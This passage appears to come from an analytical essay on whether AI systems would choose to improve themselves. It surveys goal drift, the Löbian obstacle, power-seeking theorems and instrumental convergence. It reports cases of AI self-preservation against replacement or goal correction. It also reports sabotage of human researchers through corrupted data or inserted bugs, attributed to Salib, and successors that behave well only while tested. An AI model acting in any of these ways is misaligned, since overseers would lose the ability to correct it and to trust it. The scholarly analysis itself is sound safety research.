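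Returns can also diminish because each failure is evidence that the problem is impossible. Consider the earlier system that gave X a 50% chance of being impossible and, if X is possible, gave each improvement a 50% chance of being enough. Suppose again that solving X is worth 100, and that each attempt uses resources worth 5 and the other work is worth 12. The first attempt has a 25% chance of success, so its expected value is 20 after subtracting the resources used, and the system should make it. If it fails, the next attempt has a one-in-six chance of success and an expected value of 11.7, so the system should turn to other work, even though it still gives X a one-in-three chance of being possible. Even if solving X were worth ten times as much, the system should give up after five failures.

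### Deciding whether to improve

All these calculations need estimates of the chances and costs, which also take time to make. In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating thinking as an action with its own costs and benefits. The *value of a computation* is how much it is expected to improve the decision, minus its cost. At each step, the program performs the computation with the highest value, and it acts once no computation has a positive value.

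Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, tested the idea on the board game Othello. Their program beat alpha-beta, a standard search method, while examining far fewer positions. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* described a refined version that won six of eight games against an alpha-beta search six moves deep. It examined 76,371 positions, while alpha-beta examined 4,640,323, about 60 times as many. Eight games are too few to measure the program's strength precisely, but the difference in positions examined is too large to be luck. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same principle to language models' reasoning.

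The most valuable computation for a stuck system may be a test of the proposed improvement. In the first example, other work was worth 12 and improving first was worth 10. Suppose a trial would reveal whether the improvement works, but running it subtracts 3 from the total. There is a 30% chance that the trial shows the improvement works, in which case going ahead is worth 0.5 × 100 − 5, or 45. Otherwise the system does the other work for 12. The average is 21.9, or 18.9 after subtracting 3 for the trial, which is better than either improving without a trial or going straight to the other work.

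The value of such inquiries is limited. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that the average number of computations an ideal decision-maker performs cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. In the example, a perfect forecast of whether the attempt would end in a solution would raise the system's expected value from 12 to 24.45, so the forecast is worth 12.45. If each computation costs 0.5, the system should perform no more than 25 on average before it decides.

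Hay and colleagues also examined the common shortcut of assuming that the next computation will be the last. A program that takes this shortcut tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes several results. A system can make the same mistake with improvements. Suppose it needs both a better memory and a better search method to have a 50% chance at X, each costs 5, and neither helps without the other. If the system judges them one at a time, each looks like a loss of 5, even though the two together are worth 40 after costs.

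But a system that considered every combination of improvements could spend forever on the decision. It would have to decide how long to think about improving itself, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, illustrates this regress with saving for retirement. A person can choose an amount to save, a method for choosing the amount, or a way of choosing among methods. He notes that the effort rises rapidly with each level, while the benefits soon shrink.

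The economist Barton Lipman tried to solve the problem by following the regress beyond every finite level. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), he showed that the result can represent all the options the agent perceives, including every way of thinking further, and the agent must then choose the one it perceives as best. That makes the idea consistent, but Thorstad doubts that such infinite hierarchies have much to do with the decisions that limited agents face.

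Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, pointed out that finding the best sequence of computations is often harder than solving the original problem, so a system that always tried to find it would be worse off. They proposed judging the whole program by how well it performs on its hardware across the situations it will meet. The designers can then do the computationally demanding reasoning in advance and give the system a rule that takes little computation to apply.

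A good rule of this kind need not use the inequality. A system might try a problem three times, then ask for help, and consider changing itself only if the same kind of failure kept recurring. Waiting would sometimes be a mistake, since for a few problems it would be better to self-improve immediately. The rule could still be the best program for that system to run, if identifying those problems would take more resources than the occasional mistake wastes.

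## The risk that an improved system pursues a different goal

A system that improves itself to reach a goal risks producing a version with a different goal. *Goal drift* is a change in a system's final goal caused by changing the system or building a successor. For example, if a theorem prover rewrites itself into a version whose only goal is to play chess, that version may be able to prove the theorem but never try to.

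How much of this risk is acceptable depends on the stakes. Suppose that, by the standards of its present goal, a system would gain 50 from an improvement if the goal survives and lose 100 if it does not, perhaps because the new version would take over the computers the system was using. The attempt itself costs 5. If *d* is the chance of drift, the attempt is worth

$$50(1-d) - 100d - 5 = 45 - 150d$$

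which is positive only if *d* is below 0.3. If the system would have to give up other work worth 12, *d* must be below 0.22. For a gain *G*, a loss *L*, a cost *k* and no other work, the limit is (*G* − *k*)/(*G* + *L*).

The limit applies to the combined risk from all the rounds of improvement needed to reach the goal. If each round has a 5% chance of changing the goal, the chance that it changes at some point is 26% over six rounds and just over 30% over seven. If the total gain, loss and resources used are the same in both cases, the system should go ahead if it needs six rounds but not if it needs seven.

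### Why a successor might not share the goal

The chance of drift could easily be above such a limit. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor, argued that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. People worry about building systems more capable than themselves because such systems can have almost any goal, because many goals give a system reason to take resources and resist being switched off, and because it is hard to give a system exactly the goal one intends. Salib pointed out that these reasons also apply when the builder is an AI system.

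In his simplest case, a system that makes paperclips builds a more capable one to collect steel. The steel collector starts to dismantle the hardware the paperclip maker runs on and is too powerful for the paperclip maker to stop.

Giving the successor a copy of the original goal may not help. If the paperclip maker values only the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same goal will value only its own paperclips, and the two systems will compete for the same metal. Salib expects goals of this kind to be common, because training usually has to reward a system for what it does itself. A system that got a reward whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little.

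The paperclip maker could try to avoid creating a rival by rewriting itself, or by giving both versions a shared objective function, the rule that scores a system during training. Salib answers that a system might not pursue its objective function at all. He describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a virtual world. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless.

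A system trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal into the right shape. If it then retrained itself with the same objective function, the new version might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting instead. The new version would score higher on the objective function, but it would be a disaster by the standards of the old system, which valued bending. The old system could not simply copy its actual goal into the new version, because that goal would be spread over billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to read.

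The experiment with the keys shows that a trained system's goal can differ from the one its trainers rewarded. It doesn't show how often further training changes the goal of a system that already has one, and that frequency is the number to compare with 0.3. Salib gives reasons to expect a mismatch by default. One reason is that many goals earn the same reward in training, and the system is likely to come upon an unintended one first. But a system that retrains itself starts from its present goal, and a short course of training on geometry problems may leave that goal mostly unchanged.

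### A paperclip maker that stays weak

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). The model describes a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. A paperclip AI starts with no power. If it could gain power by itself, and each increase brought in more resources than it used up, it would continue until it had taken everything.

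Gans then assumed that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. Under these assumptions, the paperclip AI never switches on a power-seeking AI, because that AI would be stronger and would spend every resource it could get, including the paperclip AI's, on becoming even stronger. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, but it can make some if it stays weak and trades for its metal.

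Gans's model still allows some self-improvement. His paperclip AI switches on research specialists because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. The specialists won't switch on a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason that the paperclip AI won't. A machine stuck on the Riemann hypothesis could therefore build a specialist in number theory without losing control.

Gans considered whether the paperclip AI could tell a power seeker to hand over what it gained and then stop. He thought the power seeker would carry on, because it could never be certain its job was finished and switching itself off would be irreversible. He was less sure about his assumption that improvement needs a separate AI. If a single system can learn and change while keeping its original goal, the restraint disappears and the paperclip AI takes everything. Gans said his paper could not settle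 whether such a system is possible.

### Proving that a change is safe

A system could safely change itself if it could first prove that the change was good. The best-known model of this is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber designed to rewrite its own code only after finding such a proof. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The second program works from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial software, its information about the environment and its utility function. It generates candidate rewrites and attempted proofs until it proves that making a particular rewrite now would bring more utility than leaving the code as it is.

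While the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so it does not accept a small gain if it can expect to find a larger one by waiting. Before making a rewrite, it must prove that the rewrite is favourable by its present standards. The rewrite may still turn out badly, because the proof covers only expected utility.

This caution means the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, however good. Some true statements cannot be proved from a given set of axioms, and others have proofs too long to find in the time available. Schmidhuber was not troubled by this and wrote that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people routinely adopt improvements without proof. An engineer who retrains a neural network on better data has good grounds to expect a better network without being able to prove it. A Gödel machine stuck on X might have to reject the change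 that would let it solve X.

A successor that acts on its own proofs raises a further difficulty. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved from its axioms that the action serves its goal. It wants to build a successor that has the same goal and axioms but finds proofs faster. The agent can't check each of the successor's future actions, because the successor is meant to find actions the agent would not have found. Instead, it has to argue in general that the successor will do only what it has proved to be good, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that whatever it does will therefore be good.

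To approve a successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, applies to any set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the axioms can prove "if there is a proof of P from these axioms, then P is true", they can also prove P. For example, if they could prove "if there is a proof from these axioms that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", they would also prove that 1 = 2. Consistent axioms therefore can't prove that everything they prove is true, so the agent can't approve a successor that reasons just as it does.

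An agent can approve a successor that assumes less than it does. Let T₀ be some basic axioms, let T₁ add the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons from T₃ can trust a successor that reasons from T₂, which can trust one that reasons from T₁, which can trust one that reasons from T₀. The chain ends there, so if the first agent needs four rounds of improvement to solve X, it will run out of successors it can trust after three, even if each is faster than the one before.

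Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but thought that these only partly resolved the puzzle. In practice, the obstacle matters most for a system that requires certainty. The owner of a family firm can hand it to her daughter without proving that the daughter's judgement is sound. A system that accepts a drift risk of up to 0.3 can likewise hand over to an improved version without proof, though it still needs some way to estimate the risk.

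### Which agents keep their goals

Omohundro argued that a system would protect its goal from change, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this is true. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

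Whether it does so depends on how it values the future. In their model, a reward one step later counts for slightly less, by a factor γ (gamma), so an average reward of *r* per step has a total value of *r*/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, that is ten times *r*. Suppose the agent expects to average 0.6 by playing good chess, and that after the change it would make arbitrary moves and average 0.1 by the original scoring. Everitt and colleagues distinguished three kinds of agent:

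- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. The change is worth 10 to it and good chess is worth 6, so it makes the change.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function but assumes that it will go on playing as it does now, whatever it does to itself. Both options look worth 6, so it might make the change by accident.
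- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts how its altered self will play. The change is worth 1 and good chess is worth 6, so it leaves its utility function alone.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent which starts out choosing optimally will only make changes that leave its later choices optimal by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had earlier concluded that an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain will not choose to alter its utility function. Everitt and colleagues' theorem drops the strict-gain requirement, so it also covers an agent that picks at random between equally good options.

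The hedonistic agent poses a problem for the shortfall argument. If the agent cannot solve X, it can rewrite its utility function so that X no longer matters, which is much easier than becoming more intelligent.

The theorem about the realistic agent has limited reach because it assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues say that future work should relax this assumption. Their agent would refuse a change that it knew would make it indifferent to chess. A real system would more often face a change that will probably make it better at chess but might make it indifferent to the game, and it would have to weigh the likely gain against that risk, as in the calculation with 50 and 100. Keeping a goal can also cause problems. A realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly chosen goal, and it may modify itself to stop exploring,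 since exploring usually lowers the reward it expects.

### Does rationality require keeping a goal?

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its goal because of how it calculates value. Omohundro and Bostrom expected rational agents to preserve their goals much more generally. Southan, Ward and Semler argued that they were wrong in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan and colleagues claim that an agent can drop a goal without ever violating this, because it has not yet failed to achieve the goal while it has it and no longer needs the means after dropping it.

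A critic objected in the comments on Southan's forum post, *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, with an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall never gets painted. The critic says that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and keeping the goal is a necessary means to it.

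Southan and colleagues had anticipated this. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to give up something it will need later, but they make an exception for the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails to achieve the goal, it no longer has that goal.

The critic seems right about Marian if she wants a blue wall. The exception makes sense only if she wants something weaker, such as never failing at a goal while she has it. Southan claims less in the discussion than the paper's title might suggest. He accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful and rational, and says only that abandoning one is not instrumentally irrational. He does not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

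If Southan and colleagues are right, a rational system could regard a change in its goals as no loss, and Salib's reason for caution would not apply to it. The shortfall argument would still fail, because a system free to drop its goals could drop X, which takes less effort than redesigning itself.

A system may also welcome some changes to its goals. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs able to improve themselves "probably will", and that they will correct whatever they regard as flaws by their current standards. An AI with something like human curiosity might decide to replace it with a calculation of how much new information is worth. The result might alarm people, but the prospect would not deter the AI. The risk of goal drift therefore gives a system a reason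 not to change itself only if it would object to the drift in advance.

### Improvements worth the risk

Some improvements carry little risk of changing a system's goal, so even a system that would object to such a change could accept them. A theorem prover that runs the same code on a computer 1,000 times faster still tries to prove the same theorem. Everitt and colleagues mention changes that would save computing time and leave behaviour essentially the same. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively safe, but says a system might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which people would probably notice. He also suspects that a very large increase in speed could change what a system cares about. For example, a simulated human brain running at enormous speed would struggle to deal with the slow world around it and might develop different priorities.

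A system can often rent faster hardware, so it may not need the factory. The more serious limitation is that extra speed barely helps with problems like subset sum, which require a better method. The safest improvements may therefore do little for a system that needs a new method.

A system could also limit drift by making exact copies of itself, which would all start with the same goal. Salib objects that copies with self-referring goals would compete, and that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways their members did not intend. A system could reduce both risks by making a few copies for one task and deleting them afterward. That might be enough for a proof that divides neatly into parts.

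Drift should also be less of a problem for a system with a simple goal. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a line of formal logic, and a small program can check whether a successor has proved it. The goal of making people's lives go well has no such definition or test. So a machine with a narrow and possibly dangerous goal might be able to improve itself with confidence, while one that cared about human welfare would hesitate. But a simple goal helps only if the system has it written down somewhere. If the goal developed during training, as Salib expects, even a simple one may be hard to find among the parameters.

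The system can test a successor before giving it control. Suppose the chance of drift is 0.4, which is too high, and that a test catches 80% of the successors that have drifted and passes all the others. Out of 100 successors, the 60 that kept the goal all pass, and so do 8 of the 40 that drifted. The chance that a passing successor has drifted is 8 in 68, or about 0.12, which is well below 0.3. However, a capable successor may recognise the test and behave as intended only until it is over.

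The limit depends most on how much the system has to lose. If a system does useful work and is stuck on one problem, drift would put the rest of its work at risk. But Minsky's machine has only one goal, a proof it cannot find, so it gets nothing whether it stays as it is or its goal drifts. Failing at its only goal gives such a system a reason to improve itself and removes most of its reason to be careful. With a gain of 50, a loss of zero and a cost of 5, the machine should accept any chance of drift below 0.9.

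The limit rises further if doing nothing is also dangerous. If the system's developers are about to replace it with a model that has a different goal, it may lose 100 by waiting. Improving itself is then better as long as 45 − 150*d* is greater than −100, which is true for any chance of drift below about 97%. Salib mentions that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, though he treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct the development of new models.

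### A plateau near human level

Salib's argument implies that the pace of AI progress will depend on the order in which a system acquires three capabilities: improving itself, seeing that an improved version might have different goals, and aligning an improved version with its present goals. If the system sees the danger before it has the other two capabilities, it will wait to improve itself until it can align the improved version. If it can improve itself before it sees the danger, it will improve for a while and then stop to work on alignment. If it learns to align improved versions before it sees any danger, it will never have a reason to pause.

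Salib thinks AI systems will be able to see the danger first, improve themselves next, and solve alignment last. To see the danger, a system only needs to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs to be good at AI research. Alignment is harder still, because there are many more ways to build a capable system than to build a capable system with a particular goal. As evidence, Salib observes that most people can follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

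He therefore predicted that when AI systems become roughly as capable as an average person, progress will level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". They would be clever enough to see the danger but not to remove it.

Salib overstates how certain it is that a system would recognize the risk of goal drift before it could improve itself. A system that can improve itself just by repeating its training with more data does not need to be good at AI research. Salib sets aside systems with no model of their own goals, because they would not be improving themselves for a reason. But a system can have a goal and some understanding of itself and still not consider that its goal might drift.

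A system could also recognize the danger without acting on it. Salib noted in 2024 that GPT-4 could explain why one AI should worry about another. This shows that GPT-4 could reproduce the argument, and many people who find the argument convincing still build more capable AI.

Salib blames competition for this, because each company or country expects the others to continue if it stops. He thinks AI systems could cooperate better. They might show each other their code, predict each other's choices if they are exact copies, or be few enough to reach an agreement. He also suggests they might hold back human researchers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their programs.

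An agreement of this kind would have to include every system able to improve itself. Suppose that 95 out of 100 such systems refuse to take the risk and five are like the ignorant agent, which does not foresee how a change will affect its later choices. If nobody stops those five, they will improve first, and the most capable systems will soon be the ones that ignored drift. The cautious majority could prevent this only if it found the five while it was still stronger.

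AI capabilities had not plateaued by late 2026. Companies had kept releasing more capable models since Salib wrote, although people still disagreed about whether any of them had reached the level he had in mind. This does not refute his prediction, because people decided to build each new model, paid for it and set the direction of the research, even where existing models did much of the work. Salib had warned that people might push AI past human level themselves. A fair test of his prediction would need a system that was free to retrain itself, had a goal that retraining would serve, and knew that retraining might change that goal.

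## For which goals the pressure arises

Premise 5 of the shortfall argument applies equally to any system that pursues a goal, but retraining helps with some goals far more than others. Bostrom claimed only that the convergent means help with "a wide range" of goals. Several researchers have tried to make this claim more precise by imagining a system whose goal they do not know and working out what it would probably do.

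### Three outcomes against one

Suppose a system has two possible first moves. One lets it choose among three outcomes later, and the other leads to a single outcome. If we know nothing about the system's goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, so there is a three in four chance that this outcome is among the three. A system that doesn't value options for their own sake would still make the move that allows the choice, because the outcome it wants is probably one of those three.

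This result applies to self-improvement only if improving keeps more outcomes open. It often does, since a theorem prover with a better search method can usually still prove whatever it could prove before. But improving takes time, and some outcomes may no longer be possible afterward. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of a system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to enhance its own cognition would only delay the milk.

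Delay can cancel the advantage of leaving more outcomes open. Suppose the value of each outcome is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and the three outcomes arrive later than the single one, which multiplies their value by γ. Before this reduction, the best of the three averages 3/4, and the chance that the single outcome falls below any given number between 0 and 1 is that number. The move that leaves three outcomes open is therefore better with probability 0.75γ. If each day of delay removes a tenth of the remaining value, the probability is 55% after three days and 49% after four. If a deadline passes before the improvement is finished, the probability is zero.

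### Optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into theorems. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. It follows an optimal policy, which is a rule of action that earns the most reward in total when each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. They defined the power of a state *s* as

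$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, and *V\** is the most the agent can collect in total from that state on. The definition subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can no longer change its current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. The 𝔼 averages over all the reward functions the agent might have. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, because it receives one random reward forever. An agent that can stay in whichever of two states is better has a power of 2/3.

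The theorems are about "most" reward functions, counted over every way of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states. If one state offers a copy of every option that another offers, at least as many shuffles give the first state more power than the second as give it less. In the model with four outcomes, if one outcome has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, three of the four possible placements of the 1 favour the move that leaves three outcomes open. Shutting down leaves the agent only one option, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The advantage of more options disappears when γ is zero, because the agent then maximises only its next reward.

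None of the theorems is about self-improvement, which fits badly into the model. An agent with an optimal policy already makes the best choice in every state, so better reasoning would not help it. An improvement could help only by changing what the agent can do, for instance by letting it reach new states. Even then, the theorems would require the improved agent to have a copy of every option it had before, but an agent that spends a week improving gets the old rewards a week late. This delay makes no difference to an agent that cares only about its average reward in the very long run, so the theorems come closest to supporting self-improvement for such agents.

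In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They required only that changing some parameter, such as the reward function used in training, can redirect the system from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. One of their examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. The rule chooses B for five of the six numbers, although it optimises nothing. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the result covers decision-making from optimal to random, including by agents that learn from their environment.

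The later result suits the shortfall argument better, because a system that is not optimal has something to improve. But it describes a tendency across parameter settings, and developers do not pick settings at random. If they all pick the number 1, every system chooses A. Turner and Tadepalli also mention a "stubborn" rule that chooses A whatever the number is, and their result does not apply to it. A company that trained its models never to alter themselves would be trying to produce something like that rule.

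### More resources, but no better method

Minsky's machine takes over the Earth to build computers. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) worked out when an agent would do this. Their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent can use and gain resources in each. They call a series of actions a *cheap lunch* if it returns all the resources it uses and produces more. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually generate more energy than it took to make them.

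Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that if an agent does not care what happens in a region, every optimal strategy extracts resources from it under two conditions. The agent must be able to get more resources from the region than it spends there, and those resources must let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. The same is true if the agent does care about the region, as long as the most it could lose there is less than what it would gain elsewhere.

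In the paper's illustration, each region is a row of digits. The agent can permanently ruin a digit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. As long as enough 0s remain in those regions, it ruins all the digits, or all but one, in any region it does not care about.

These theorems support resource acquisition much better than self-improvement. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can represent "intelligence enhancement" only crudely. Their example is an agent that can normally act only once every hundred turns but can act more often once it has certain resources. That would make the agent faster, which barely helps with a problem that needs a new method. Their agent also always picks the best available strategy, so it has no poor method to replace. They thought that agents with limited reasoning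 might have further convergent goals, such as becoming more rational, but left this for future work.

The model also has no penalty for delay. Only the final state of the universe counts, and the agent decides when to stop, so it loses nothing by preparing for a century unless something it cares about decays in the meantime. That assumption suits a system looking for a proof with no deadline, but not one asked to fetch milk promptly.

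### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow examined Bostrom's list of convergent goals. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia and randomly assigned the value it places on each way the world might turn out, independently of the others. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. But he found three biases in more complicated choices.

The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act whose result is certain has one random value, which may be very high or very low. If an act leads to any of four results with equal probability, its expected value is the average of four random values. This average is usually nearer the middle, so the act is less often the best one available. If the values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its results' squared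 probabilities, which is 1 for the certain act and 0.5 for the act with four results.

Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and changing her desires now would make her certain to choose the second. If she keeps them, she can take whichever prize she now prefers. If a prize won with changed desires counts as a separate outcome, she is comparing the better of two random values with a third, so she prefers to keep her desires two times in three.

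Finally, Sia favours acts that give her more choices later. Gallow describes a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when she takes one. With 100 prizes, the first has only a 1 in 100 chance of being her favourite, so she will almost certainly wait on the first day.

Gallow found no bias towards cognitive enhancement as such. Sia cannot predict what she will choose once she is more intelligent, so enhancement may leave more to chance, which counts against it. Her tendency to keep her desires also counts against any improvement that might change them. Her preference for having more choices could count in favour of enhancement, even when it is dangerous. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with playing, so a Sia who picks a plan at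 the start and keeps to it will probably play. A risky redesign that led to many further choices could attract her in the same way.

Even a real bias may make little difference to what we should expect. Gallow points out that someone who is asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that his models contain no action that resembles enhancement, because nothing Sia does puts her in a better position to act later. The commenter accepted that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two particular plans, but argued that nearly all of the *best* plans might still begin with an improvement, which is what people mean by instrumental convergence. The commenter proposed a model in which an agent makes a long series of small changes to the world and can start with an action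 that makes all its later changes bigger.

A small version of that model shows where the disagreement lies. A counter starts at 0, and a system has ten steps to move it. An ordinary step moves the counter by −1, 0 or 1. On the first step, the system can instead improve itself, and each later step then moves the counter by −10, 0 or 10. Each of these four first steps leaves 3⁹, or 19,683, ways to continue. If the value of each complete sequence is unrelated to the values of the others, as Gallow assumes, the best sequence is equally likely to begin with any of the four, so the chance that it begins with self-improvement is one in four.

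Now suppose the system cares only about where the counter ends up and values nearby positions alike. The numbers from −94 to 94 are split into nine blocks of 21, and each block has a random value. Without improving, the system can finish only in the middle block, which runs from −10 to 10. If it improves first, it can reach any of the nine. So in eight cases out of nine, the system has to improve to reach the best block, and in the remaining case it can reach that block whether or not it improves.

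The commenter seems right about goals like this one. Others in the discussion also thought it unrealistic to treat the values of similar worlds as unrelated, and few goals would make 21 degrees an excellent room temperature and 21.1 degrees a terrible one. But the advantage of improving depends on having time. If the system has only one step, ordinary moves can leave the counter at −1, 0 or 1 and improving leaves it at 0, which favours not improving by three outcomes to one.

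### What the counting leaves out

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real AI systems from results of this kind. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he separates the claim that something would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, a system that would benefit from being more intelligent might not try to improve itself, because the attempt would damage its other goals.

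Thorstad also shows that the results can depend on how a model divides the environment into states. In the model of Turner and colleagues, shutdown is a single state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If a sensible agent would not go there because the states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. If it would go, its designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

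The three-to-one model has this weakness too. Suppose the single outcome that the second move can lead to is a finished report, and the system can print it in any of four typefaces. The second move now has four possible outcomes and the first has three, so the odds change from three to one in favour of the first move to four to three against it. A system that doesn't care about typefaces will behave just as before. To count outcomes properly, we have to know something about the system's goal, because the goal determines which differences matter to it.

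We usually know something about a system's goals, because developers choose what to train it for. Thorstad objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. Someone who meets an old lady can help, insult, mug or murder her, and most ways of shuffling the values of those four acts make something other than helping the best choice. That is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. Similarly, the share of all possible goals that favour self-improvement may be very different from the share among the goals of systems that people train to finish ordinary tasks on time.

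Thorstad claims that the theorems do not establish that trained systems will have a dangerous incentive. He does not show that they will lack the incentive, so evidence about actual training has to settle the question. One commenter on Gallow's draft similarly argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that training produces.

### Goals that are easy or hard to please

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks the sceptics have missed a reason for agents to seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) considers agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. On one of its definitions, an agent gains power if it can still bring about every set of probabilities over results that it could before, and some others as well. An agent with an unknown goal is then more likely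 than not to choose the more powerful position, because it loses nothing by doing so and may gain. If that position extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and would accept at least a small risk to reach it.

Unlike Turner's theorems, Tarsney's argument covers self-improvement directly. He treats it as a way of gaining information, since a better reasoner can learn more from the evidence it already has. Good proved that free information never makes an agent worse off on average, because the agent can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway.

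Real self-improvement uses resources, though, and Tarsney also assumes that his agents are certain their goals will not change. A system can ignore a fact it has learned, but if a redesign gives it a new goal, it will no longer have a reason to undo the redesign. So his result fits best when the improvement uses few resources and is unlikely to change the system's goals, such as moving to a faster computer that would otherwise be idle.

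Tarsney then proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict such agents' choices in every case. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can take one of two paths. On the first, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. On the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. Which path gives it more power depends on what it wants:

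| Agent | Expected value of ruling one outcome out | Expected value of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome is worth 1, nine are worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

This matters for self-improvement because different improvements resemble different paths. Minsky's machine is very hard to please, since only a proof has any value to it. It should accept a redesign that makes a proof likelier, even if everything else about its future becomes less predictable. A system that controls a hospital's heating is easy to please, because almost any day is fine as long as the heating stays on. If it seeks any improvement, it should choose one that prevents breakdowns rather than a radical redesign that could cause them.

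Tarsney's main exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could serve an agent's goal better, whatever that goal is, and *nearly* absolute power is nearly as good. Most of his agents would find such power tempting unless their prospects were already excellent or the attempt required giving up a great deal. If future AI systems exist alongside many others of similar strength, he thinks knowing that power is useful for many different goals may help little in predicting what they will do.

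### Goals that a system can finish

A *bounded goal* is one that a system can fully achieve with limited effort, such as Bostrom's example of making 32 paperclips. He pointed out that a machine with this goal can never be completely sure it has succeeded. It could count the paperclips, measure them, and then check the measurements. If it maximises the probability of success and checking has no downside, it will keep checking forever, and may acquire more resources to do so.

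This changes if each check uses even a small amount of resources that the system values. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the paperclips, and each check finds and corrects 90% of the remaining faults. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.9 percentage points and the second by 0.09. If the system values the resources for a check as much as a 0.1-point increase in that probability, it will check once and stop. After that, even a perfect inspector could add only 0.1 points, so redesigning itself to become one would hardly ever be worthwhile.

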